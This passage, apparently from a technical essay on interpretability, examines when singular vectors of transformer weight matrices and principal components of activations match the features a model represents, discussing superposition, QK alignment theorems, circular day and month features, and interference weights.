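which has rank one. The SVD returns the correct line as a single direction. Its output vector combines both outputs, and its singular value, √(s₁² + s₂²), gives only their combined strength. A feature with strength 5 and nothing opposite it would have the same singular value as two opposite features with strengths 3 and 4. An analyst has to inspect both ends of the line, and deleting the term removes both features.

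The Conjecture researchers inspected both ends of the singular vectors and found that the two ends usually covered different aspects of the same broad subject. The first singular vector almost always had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. One commenter suggested that if models store information along half-lines, which the commenter called rays, the SVD finds the wrong kind of object. That is a fair description of the sign problem, but this problem is the easiest of these to work around, because the analyst can read each end separately. It is harder to tell whether the two ends are real features or an artefact of subtraction.

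### The same algebra in PCA

Activations behave in the same way. If h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ and the feature values are uncorrelated, with variances a₁ to aₙ, the covariance matrix of the activations is

C = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₙwₙwₙᵀ.

The covariance matrix used in PCA has the same form as MᵀM, with variances in place of squared strengths, so its eigenvectors mix overlapping features in the same proportions. If two features are 60° apart and have equal variances, the eigenvectors point along the sum and difference of the feature directions. A feature that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so a rare feature has low variance. When it overlaps with a common feature, the leading eigenvector lies closer to the common feature's direction.

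Correlations between features also cause a problem for PCA that the SVD of a weight matrix avoids. If two features tend to occur together, the covariance matrix contains cross terms even when their directions are perpendicular. If the two features also have equal variances, the principal components are the sum and difference of their directions, however weak the correlation.

Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, classify SVD and PCA as methods for models with no more features than dimensions. They justify the SVD by the Eckart–Young theorem, which gives the best k-dimensional subspace for reconstructing the activations. The theorem does not determine the axes, because any k independent directions in that subspace reconstruct the activations equally well. For example, two features 60° apart in a plane satisfy the assumption of few features, but PCA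 misses both if their variances are equal. The features must therefore also be nearly perpendicular for these methods to find them.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that a covariance matrix over N neurons has rank at most N, so it cannot reveal more than N features, even though a larger dictionary might contain more.

PCA also discards information that could help identify the features. Suppose three features 120° apart are sparse and equally common. Most data points then lie near one of three rays, but their covariance is a multiple of the identity, the same as for a round cloud. A sparse autoencoder can use the rays because it is trained to represent each point with only a few active directions.

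### Many small overlaps

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, one might hope that overlaps are too small to matter. Consider 24,576 feature directions in the 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 small, or 32 for every dimension. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues include in their survey, gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap among n unit vectors in d dimensions:

largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

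Here it is only 0.036, so directions about 88° apart are not ruled out. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that builds artificial activations from known features, notes that random unit vectors typically have an overlap of order 1/√d, which is also 0.036 for 768 dimensions, although some pairs overlap more by chance.

PCA depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, which is large even though each overlap is tiny. If the directions are isotropic and every feature has variance 1, the covariance matrix is 32 times the identity. The variance along any one feature's direction is then 32, of which the feature itself contributes 1 and the overlaps with the other 24,575 features contribute 31. Every other direction also has variance 32, so PCA cannot distinguish the feature directions from the rest.

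A real packing would not be perfectly even. If the directions are random, the variances of the principal components range from about 22 to about 44, and the components are well defined. These components reflect chance variation in the directions, and each mixes thousands of features.

An unusually strong feature can still stand out, but it needs a larger advantage than the two-feature example suggests. In the limit of large matrices, random matrix theory gives the squared cosine between that feature and the first principal component as

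1 − (n/d)/(s² − 1)²,

where s is the feature's standard deviation relative to the others and the formula holds when s² − 1 exceeds √(n/d). For s = 3 and n/d = 32 this is exactly one half, so the component lies 45° from the feature. When a feature three times as strong had only one competitor, the error was 3°. Below about s = 2.6 the first component carries essentially no trace of the feature.

No attention or MLP matrix in GPT-2 small can have 24,576 perpendicular outputs, so these numbers describe activations better than the weights of heads and MLP layers. A single head may also read far fewer features than the residual stream contains. If those few features are nearly perpendicular and differ in strength, the head's singular vectors can match them, and the alignment theorems state when this happens.

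### The objections of 2022 and the replies

Commenters on the Conjecture post raised most of these problems. One wrote that the SVD can never recover the packing described by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space, because the SVD returns no more vectors than the rank of the matrix. The commenter suggested sparse coding instead. The researchers agreed about the limit and said they were already working on sparse coding. But they argued that the SVD might still find a reasonable fraction of the relevant directions, since nobody knows how much of the available room networks use. They added that if a network places related features close together, a singular vector might be "some kind of useful average of them".

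The first defence holds for a feature that is much stronger than its competitors, such as one with a strength of 3 against one with a strength of 1. It fails for the weaker feature of that pair and for features of similar strength. Whether the decomposition recovers a reasonable fraction of the features therefore depends on how unequal their strengths are in a real matrix and how many features the matrix reads. The researchers noted that they were decomposing weights and did not necessarily expect a weight matrix to contain a dense packing of its own.

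The second defence works well for a tight group. With ten features of equal strength, each pair 60° apart, the first singular vector points along their average, has singular value 2.35, and lies 42° from each feature. An analyst would probably recognise the theme the ten share. But the other nine singular values are all 0.71, so their directions are arbitrary contrasts among the features, and the decomposition does not recover the individual features.

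There is some evidence that related features group together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each word served as a known feature, with realistic correlations between words. When the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when training penalised large weights. Interference can be useful in such an arrangement. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so when "December" is present, the overlap between their directions helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas".

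Prieto and colleagues describe PCA as a form of superposition. If the feature values vary only within an m-dimensional subspace, m principal components reconstruct all of them exactly, however many features there are, and the interference with each feature is proportional to its own signal. PCA can therefore find exactly the subspace a network needs. This supports using the SVD to find subspaces, though the principal components still need not correspond to words.

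The idea of an average fails for the months, whose directions formed a circle in the same experiments, with seasonal words next to the months they accompany. Twelve unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle average to zero, and their outer products add up to six times the identity on the plane. The decomposition can therefore identify the plane, but its two axes have no special meaning. The average is also of little use when unrelated features overlap only because there are more features than dimensions.

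The clean token lists support the researchers' view. If most singular vectors after the first were arbitrary contrasts among many features, their lists should mix several themes. But many had a single theme, which suggests that at least some heads do not contain large groups of equally strong, overlapping features. A single theme could still be an average of several narrower features, and the labelling was subjective.

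Another commenter argued that, judging by the graph in the post, nearly all the singular values of one OV matrix were either about 10 or about 0, and that values this close together would leave the singular vectors thoroughly mixed. The researchers replied that the graph was misleading because it included the hundreds of essentially zero values beyond the 64th, which made the rest look equal on a logarithmic scale. When they replotted the 64 meaningful values, these fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbours.

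This answers the charge that the vectors are completely undetermined, but the margin is modest. If the values fall steadily from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. The absolute gaps, which matter for stability, shrink from about 0.4 at the top to less than 0.03 at the bottom. The last few singular vectors are therefore much more sensitive to small changes in the weights than the first few. (The researchers noted that the first few values actually fall faster than this, which makes the top directions safer still.)

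Overlap can mix features even when the singular values are well spaced. Two equally strong features with a cosine of 0.05 have singular values about 5% apart, because the overlap itself pushes the values apart. An OV matrix with that spacing could therefore have singular vectors that are equal mixtures of two nearly perpendicular features.

A larger study, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), gives some guidance on which directions reflect learning. It compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the spectrum expected of random matrices. Some types of matrix stayed close to that spectrum, while others departed strongly from it, among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. In those regions the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, which the paper treats as evidence that the singular vectors capture significant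 directions in the data. An analyst who examines only the largest singular values may therefore miss learned structure among the smallest, where the absolute gaps between values can be small. The overlap with the covariance eigenvectors is weaker evidence about individual features, because those eigenvectors mix overlapping features for the same algebraic reason that singular vectors do.

The researchers conceded that a network might do its real semantic processing along intermediate directions, each a combination of several singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out. This happens in the example with equal strengths, because each true input is a weighted sum of the two singular vectors.

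## When singular vectors match features

The examples above fixed the feature directions in advance. In a real network, training shapes the features and weights together, so they can adjust to each other. If training made the features that a head uses perpendicular to one another, the SVD of that head could return them exactly, even if many other features overlapped in the residual stream. Franco and colleagues argue that this tends to happen, and theirs is the most detailed defence of reading features from singular vectors. They study QK matrices, using a toy model, three theorems and indirect evidence from attention scores in GPT-2 and Pythia. In a lay summary for the ICML conference, they limit the claim to "many cases".

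### A toy model with an attention head

The toy model extends the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of feature values f into a shorter vector Wf and reconstructs f from it. Franco and colleagues treat the compressed vectors as tokens and add one attention head. The head scores a query token r against a key token s as rᵀΩs, where Ω is its QK matrix. A table of numbers Tᵢⱼ sets what the head should attend to. If feature i has strength fᵢ in the query and feature j has strength fⱼ in the key, the pair contributes Tᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ to a target score. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the head's attention and the attention that the target scores would produce. Because W and Ω are both learned, the experimenters can check after training whether they agree.

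Without the head, training arranged 20 features in 10 dimensions as ten opposite pairs, which is an isotropic arrangement. Franco and colleagues then set a single entry of T to 1, so that the head should attend when feature 0 was present in the query and feature 1 in the key. After training, Ω had one large singular value. Its left singular vector lay along feature 0 and its right singular vector along feature 1. Features 0 and 1 were also now perpendicular to all the others, and the other 18 shared the remaining eight dimensions.

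A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target values falling from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features of interest aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the targets.

Singular vectors and features aligned one pair at a time. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector reached its final position after about 1,500 of 10,000 training steps, while the feature it came to match hardly moved. The second singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly moved too.

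Alignment held in further runs with up to three times as many features as dimensions, with heads of 4 to 10 dimensions, and across five random seeds. By default, each feature was present in 52% of tokens, which is far from sparse, but alignment held down to about 4%. Below that, the pairs occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. Alignment also appeared with rotary position embeddings, as long as the experimenters decomposed the QK matrix for a distance of zero between the tokens.

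In the larger run, the 40 features of interest took up perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, which left about ten dimensions for the other 60 features. The SVD could recover the 40 because they had left superposition. The result supports the idea that a head's own features can leave superposition, but it does not show that the SVD can recover features that are still in it.

### Detectors and features

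Theorem 1 covers a head with one pair of interest, a query feature x₁ and a key feature y₁. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in queries, and let the columns of Y be those that can occur in keys. An ideal head would give the pair a score of 1 and every other combination of features a score of 0, so XᵀΩY would have a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by X on the left and by Yᵀ on the right turns this into (XXᵀ)Ω(YYᵀ) = x₁y₁ᵀ, which gives

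Ω = (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ y₁ᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹.

This matrix has rank one. Its left singular vector points along (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ and its right singular vector along (YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁. Franco and colleagues call these whitened features, because the inverse matrices shrink the directions in which the features have a lot of combined weight and stretch the others.

With more features than dimensions, a reading vector usually can't be perpendicular to every feature except x₁, as the ideal requires. The whitened feature is then the best least-squares approximation to that ideal. The formal proof uses the attention that this matrix produces as the training target and shows that the same matrix is the unique optimum for a head trained towards that target. So the whitened form comes from the choice of target, and the theorem shows that training through a softmax recovers it. For heads trained on the simpler targets Tᵢⱼ, the evidence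 comes from the toy model.

A whitened feature is a detector, meaning a vector that measures how strongly a feature is present, and it may point in a different direction from the feature. Suppose two features are 60° apart in a plane and the head uses only x₁. The whitened vector is then (4x₁ − 2x₂)/3, which is 30° from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂. Its dot product with an activation is f₁, with no interference from f₂, whereas the dot product with x₁ would add half of f₂.

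The difference matters when an analyst edits activations, because a detector is suited to reading a feature but not to writing it. Suppose an activation contains only feature 1, at strength 1. Deleting its component along the detector leaves x₂/2, so the edit removes feature 1 but introduces feature 2 at half strength. Moving along the detector to add feature 1 also subtracts some of feature 2.

Multiplying the detector by XXᵀ recovers the feature. Computing XXᵀ directly requires a list of the features, which an analyst of a real model doesn't have. But if the features occur independently and equally often, as the theorem assumes, the covariance matrix of the activations is proportional to XXᵀ and can be used instead. If some features are more common than others, the covariance gives them more weight, but so would the best detector for such data.

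If the features are isotropic, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so whitening changes only the length of a vector and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Franco and colleagues use this corollary to explain the toy results. Isotropy was the worst case for PCA, where every feature contributed to the decomposed matrix, but here the matrix contains only the pair of features that the head uses. The other features only cause interference, which isotropy spreads evenly over all directions.

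The theorem extends to several pairs only under further conditions. The same algebra gives (XXᵀ)⁻¹XTYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹, which for isotropic features is proportional to the sum of Tᵢⱼxᵢyⱼᵀ over all i and j. The SVD returns the features in such a sum only if they are nearly perpendicular and their strengths differ.

The table T also has to pair the features one to one, as it does in these experiments. Suppose instead that a head should attend equally from one query feature x to two key features, y₁ and y₂. The matrix is then x(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ. Even if y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular, its right singular vector lies 45° from each of them. The sum y₁ + y₂ is a fair description of what this head uses, because the head doesn't distinguish between the two features, but the rest of the model may still use them separately.

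### Why the features become perpendicular

Several feature pairs can align with singular vectors only if the features of interest become perpendicular. Franco and colleagues attribute this perpendicularity to the reconstruction loss, and in Theorem 3 they argue for it in a case with two query features and two key features. The QK matrix is fixed, and the first pair already lies along its top singular vectors. The second pair can move, and the loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)(y₁·y₂)² for overlap between the key features. At the optimum, the penalty cannot exceed the reduction in attention loss that the overlap provides. If some perpendicular arrangement achieves the lowest possible attention loss, overlap cannot reduce that loss further, so it must be zero at the optimum.

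The proof is sound, but it assumes a penalty on all overlap, and the ReLU autoencoder has no such penalty. Without the head, the autoencoder placed its features in opposite pairs, which overlap as strongly as two distinct directions can. Reconstruction loss alone therefore cannot explain why the features of interest became perpendicular.

Feature 0 probably gets its own direction because of the attention head. If another feature pointed opposite to feature 0, the ReLU could remove the resulting negative interference from the reconstruction, but a QK matrix has no ReLU. A head that raises its score when feature 0 is present would lower it when the opposite feature is present, even though the target for that feature is zero. Giving feature 0 its own direction removes this error.

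A model can reserve perpendicular directions for the features of one head, but not for those of every head. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so it could have 64 pairs of interest, or 128 features. Six such heads would use up all 768 dimensions of the stream, and the model has 144 heads. Real heads may use far fewer features than that, and they may share them. The SVD also requires only that each head's own features be nearly perpendicular to each other, which is a weaker condition than the toy model meets. Franco and Crovella rely on this "local non-superposition" assumption, which Elhage and colleagues had suggested for features that occur together. A model with a single head cannot show whether training finds such an arrangement, and Franco and colleagues list how singular vectors are allocated among many heads as an open question.

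### Features that crowd into some directions

Real features are unlikely to be isotropic, and Theorem 2 bounds how far the top singular vector can then be from the feature. For N features in D dimensions, XXᵀ can be written as (N/D)(I + E), where the size of E is the largest proportion by which the features' combined weight along any direction differs from the average. The theorem requires this deviation to be below 1/2 for both queries and keys. If it equals e for both, the sine of the angle between the top singular vector and the feature is less than τ/(1 − τ), where τ = 4e + 4e² must be below 1.

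The guarantee is useful over a narrower range than the condition of 1/2 allows. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when τ is below 1/2, which requires e to be below about 0.11. To guarantee an angle under 30°, e must be below about 0.08.

Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions, to estimate how far real features deviate. They took published dictionaries for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, and found deviations from 10 to 55 depending on the layer. A deviation of 10 means that along some direction the features have eleven times the average weight. SAE dictionaries are an imperfect substitute for the true features, but even in the best layer the deviation would have to be about ninety times smaller for the theorem to guarantee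 anything.

Features can stay aligned with singular vectors even when a bound does not apply, so Franco and colleagues simulated such cases. They froze 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained only the head, with four pairs of interest. The eight features in these pairs were initially perpendicular to each other, and the other twelve formed opposite pairs in the remaining two dimensions. They then stretched the whole space along one random direction, raising the deviation to as much as 50. Even with the deviation near 50, the mean cosine between the features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

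A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41°. The measure takes each feature's best match among all ten singular vectors, and even a random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.61. Two features can also match the same singular vector. However, the test was hard, because at a deviation of 50, the lines of two features that started out perpendicular typically lie about 34° apart. Four perpendicular vectors could match four such features with an average cosine of only about 0.77.

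The singular vectors may therefore have matched the features about as closely as perpendicular vectors can, but still not closely enough to be treated as the features. Multiplying the singular vectors by XXᵀ improved the match significantly, which supports interpreting them as detectors.

The simulation also started from an arrangement that allowed exact alignment, and it distorted that arrangement along only one direction. A real dictionary could be uneven in many directions, and its features need not have started out perpendicular.

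Franco and colleagues raise a related worry themselves. Some singular vectors in real models may align with "cone directions", which are over-represented among the features, and not with any particular feature. They reply that earlier studies often found singular vectors interpretable, so many of them probably do not have this problem. The reply is weakest for the top singular vectors. In the Conjecture study of GPT-2 medium, the first singular vector almost always separated frequent tokens from rare ones, as one might expect of a direction that most features share. (That study did not focus on QK matrices, so the evidence is only suggestive.)

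### More pairs than dimensions

A head of dimension H can give at most H pairs their own singular direction. Franco and colleagues trained five-dimensional heads on five to ten pairs and ten-dimensional heads on ten to twenty. Targets declined steadily from the most important pair to the least. To their surprise, the most important pairs each kept their own singular direction, while the least important ones all shared the direction with the smallest singular value.

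The head no longer separates the pairs that share a direction, so it may attend when a query feature from one pair meets a key feature from another. The rest of the decomposition remains interpretable. If real heads behave this way, an analyst can trust the singular vectors with large singular values and should expect those with the smallest ones to mix features.

The steady decline in targets probably helps produce this neat result, because it gives the head an obvious set of pairs to drop. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a head on a task without such a ranking. Each key token contained two hidden variables, with r₁ and r₂ components that varied independently. The query contained the values of one of 16 keys, and the head had to attend to that key. The head kept the components separate as long as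 r₁ + r₂ did not exceed its dimension. When the sum was larger, components of the two variables interacted in the attention score, and the interference was not confined to a few weak components.

Lee and colleagues also used the SVD in a way that avoids the problem of unknown axes. They averaged the products of query and key vectors over cases where the key matched the query on one variable, subtracted the same average over cases where it did not, and decomposed the difference rather than the QK matrix itself. Both sets of cases had the same values of the other variable, so its contribution cancelled. The SVD correctly gave the number of components and the subspace they occupied until the head ran out of dimensions. In one example, a variable with three binary components appeared in the recovered subspace as the eight corners of a cube. When the researchers exchanged two keys' coordinates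 in the subspaces for both variables, all the attention moved from one key to the other.

The method requires the analyst to choose the variable in advance, but Lee and colleagues point out that a variable defined by people may not be the unit the model uses. In their toy model, for example, the head split each variable into its independent components.

The two studies don't establish how often real heads exceed their capacity, and nobody has counted the features that a head in a language model responds to. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes crowding less harmful, because it gives the most weight to the highest score and suppresses small errors in the others.

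### Features that occur together

The theorems also assume that features occur independently, which they rarely do in text. Elhage and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders on correlated features. When there were enough dimensions, training placed features that occur together in perpendicular directions. One model had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, with all the features in a set present or absent together. The directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the sets. This should help the SVD match features, since a head processing one kind of text would mostly receive features from one set.

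Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent six features in only two dimensions. The features came in three pairs. The members of each pair were always present or absent together, but their strengths were independent. When the features were present less than about 5% of the time, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As this frequency rose, the pairs collapsed one after another, and all three had collapsed by about 25%. For a collapsed pair with directions a and b, the model represents only the principal component (a + b)/√2 and discards the difference.

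If a model has merged features a and b and no longer stores them separately, a singular vector along (a + b)/√2 describes it accurately. But two distinct, overlapping features of equal strength also give this vector, so an analyst should look for a second singular vector that contrasts them before concluding that the model has merged them.

Elhage and colleagues used simple correlations. Prieto and colleagues studied how richer correlations determine the arrangement of features. They began with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The same features with the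 same correlations can therefore be ideal for the SVD or impossible for it to separate, depending only on the number of dimensions.

Most language model training penalises large weights, which favours the PCA-like arrangement. According to Prieto and colleagues, this is because reconstructing d features separately needs a sum of squared weights of about d, while projecting onto the m main directions of variation needs only m. A real model may therefore keep related features close together even where it has room to separate them.

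Correlation can also leave a feature with hardly any signal of its own. An autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present. In real passages it did much better, explaining over half of the word's variance, because related words contributed to the readout for "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when those words appeared without it. A direction that predicts "Beatles" well in such a model is largely a direction for the surrounding topic. If a head's singular vector pointed along that direction, its token list would look coherent even though the vector measured what several features share.

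One of their counts supports using the SVD, at least for attention heads. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half the variance of only 522 words, the most frequent ones. Another 4,073 words were recoverable only with the ReLU. Since a QK matrix reads linearly, a head given such a code could read the 522 words by this standard but would have trouble with the rest. Features packed too closely for the SVD to separate may often be packed too closely for the head to read as well, although the softmax could again make some of them readable.

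### Features that fill a plane

So far each feature has had a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features may need more than one. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog would be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible, and should be analyzed as a whole rather than one axis at a time.

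To find candidate multi-dimensional features, researchers grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually lay in the second and third principal components. The first component was an "intensity" direction common to the whole group, so an analyst who looked only at that component could not have distinguished one day from another.

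*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where the circles come from. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. The eigenvectors of a table of these frequencies are sine and cosine waves around the year, in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Word embeddings learn the leading eigenvectors, and the slowest sine and cosine together place the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved this for simple embedding models and found the same shapes in large language models. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the axes within the circle's plane are arbitrary, and in real data small irregularities in the text determine which axes a decomposition returns.

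Whether this counts as a failure of the SVD depends on what the plane contains. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record the presence of something from features that record a value, such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained a small network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities. No city occurred with another more often than chance, so correlations could not have produced any structure. A linear readout still explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. Keeping only the two directions for the coordinates preserved 93% accuracy, and removing them reduced it to 22%. For such a network, it would be enough for a decomposition to return the plane, because rotated axes would describe it as well as north and east. If a plane instead holds seven separate features, one for each day of the week, the SVD recovers their span but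 misses all or nearly all of the features.

The days of the week look more like seven separate states than like a continuous angle. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, as if position on the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving a representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along another direction changed it by one to two hours.

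Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly later layers responded to small changes at each point of the plane. The response was weakest along seven spokes, one for each day, and rose between them. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the representation moved inwards along one spoke rather than across to the other. They caution that researchers do not fully understand what low sensitivity implies, and that days are discrete, so continuous quantities such as colour may behave differently. For days at least, the plane seems to hold seven directions, but the SVD can supply only two axes for it.

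An analyst who finds the right plane must still show that the model computes with it. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle while the model answered questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?", and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the circle was the basic unit of the computation.

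*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B has circles for days and months but does not add by rotating around them. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18 does the addition for months, days, hours and ordinary numbers alike, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Copying the relevant subspace from a question about months into a plain addition prompt made the model give the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. At the position where the answer forms, the circle of months appears only several layers after the addition.

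The two findings are compatible if the circle encodes which month the question names and the model computes the sum in other directions. They show that a plane can be prominent in the activations, and even affect the answer, without being where the model does the calculation. The SVD of a weight matrix has an advantage over PCA here because it starts from what a component can read.

### Telling the cases apart

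A top singular vector can be a feature, a detector for a feature, or a direction that several features share. To distinguish the first two, one can multiply the vector by the covariance matrix of the activations that the component reads. If the direction hardly changes, whitening has had little effect, and the vector can be used both to read the feature and to write it. If the direction changes a lot, the vector is better understood as a detector, and the new direction is the better estimate of the feature.

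A shared direction can pass this check too. The leading principal component of the activations is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so multiplying by that matrix leaves its direction unchanged, and it may well be a cone direction or the common part of a cluster. An analyst has to look at the inputs to recognise this case. If inputs with different features project equally strongly onto the vector, and other singular vectors or a small subspace distinguish them, the vector represents what those inputs have in common. In the toy experiments, a singular vector was most likely to be an individual feature when the head had few pairs to match, clearly different targets for each, and enough dimensions to keep them perpendicular.

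## Interference in the weights and functions spread over several heads

Even with a complete and correct list of a model's features, an analyst would still have to find out which features act on which others. When the residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions, the features can't all be orthogonal, and some connections in the weights exist only because of this overlap. A head's singular vectors describe all of its connections, useful or not, and cover only that head's share of any function that several heads perform together.

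### Connections that serve no purpose

Suppose one part of a model writes feature j along the direction aⱼ, and a later part reads feature i by projecting onto bᵢ. If the matrix M lies between them, the strength of the connection from feature j to feature i is

Gᵢⱼ = bᵢᵀMaⱼ.

Researchers call this number a virtual weight because the model does not store it, but it can be computed by multiplying stored matrices. With n features at each end, G has n² entries, but its rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the path.

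In the pentagon from the toy models, five features pass through two dimensions, and each should come out unchanged. Ideally G would be the identity matrix, but that has rank five, and a path through two dimensions has rank at most two. The entries of G are actually 1 for the five wanted connections, 0.31 for the ten connections between neighbours, and −0.81 for the ten others. Rescaling cannot remove the unwanted entries, because any diagonal matrix with five nonzero diagonal entries also has rank five.

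The strongest unwanted connections here do less damage than some weaker ones because they are negative, so the ReLU removes the errors they cause whenever only one feature is active.

Chris Olah named this problem weight superposition in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The compressed matrix is roughly the sum of the terms cᵢⱼyᵢxⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ is the ideal strength of the connection from input direction xⱼ to output direction yᵢ. Two connections interfere in proportion to the overlap of their inputs times the overlap of their outputs. If both overlaps are 0.3, the interference is 0.09, but if the connections share an input and their outputs overlap by 0.3, it is 0.3.

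Olah later doubted that the compressed weights are such a sum. For example, a model might need to double each of two features that it stores as opposites on one line. The sum gives that line a weight of 2 + 2 = 4, but a weight of 2 already doubles both features, so they can share it.

### A toy model with known connections

The doubling example comes from *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), which defines interference weights in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight. In the second, a virtual weight counts as interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

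The first test case was a ReLU autoencoder, treated as a circuit that should copy each of 100 features through 20 dimensions. Two models trained from different random starts both had clearly positive useful weights, but their interference weights were unrelated. An analyst could have separated the useful weights from the interference by size. That made the test too easy, because an earlier study of a one-layer language model had found a feature whose useful and useless connections overlapped in size.

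They therefore built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The model had to learn y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse table of connections and v is a constant vector. The features fall into eight blocks, and only about a tenth of the possible connections within each block exist, so there are roughly 200 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. In this model the useful and useless weights did overlap in size.

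Testing every connection by removal takes too much computation for a large model, since ten million features would have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Olah and colleagues compared scores that take less computation, such as the size of a weight, its average effect on the data, and how often its two features are active together. These scores looked more promising for finding the connections that mattered most to the loss than for finding every useful one. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note's claims with "low confidence throughout", like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

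Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later replicated the behaviour in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but they could do so reliably only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features. They also pointed out that removing connections one at a time ignores how connections interact. Their method learns a ranking by removing many connections together, and it separated useful connections from useless ones much better than the 2025 scores did. Removing enough low-ranked connections gave the model a lower loss than keeping all of them.

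### Interference in a trained transformer

Unlike the toy model, a language model has no known answer. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer small enough to examine almost exhaustively. It has 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional stream, four heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To get interpretable units inside the MLP, they trained a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output using a sparse set of features. They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

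They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's influence on the predicted probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, it is

½w² · E[s²p(1 − p)],

where s is the activity of the source, p is the probability that the model gives the token, and E is the average over the data. A weight of 3 from a fully active source scores about 1.1 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0045 when p is 0.001. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

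In one example, the model was completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and the correct continuation, "E", came second. The spurious weight connects two vocabulary tokens, so badly extracted features cannot explain it.

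The size of a weight was sometimes a good guide to whether it was helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and led to sensible Chinese continuations. For one that responds mainly to French word endings, the largest weights led to Arabic script, and sorting by effectiveness still left some harmful weights among the helpful ones. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

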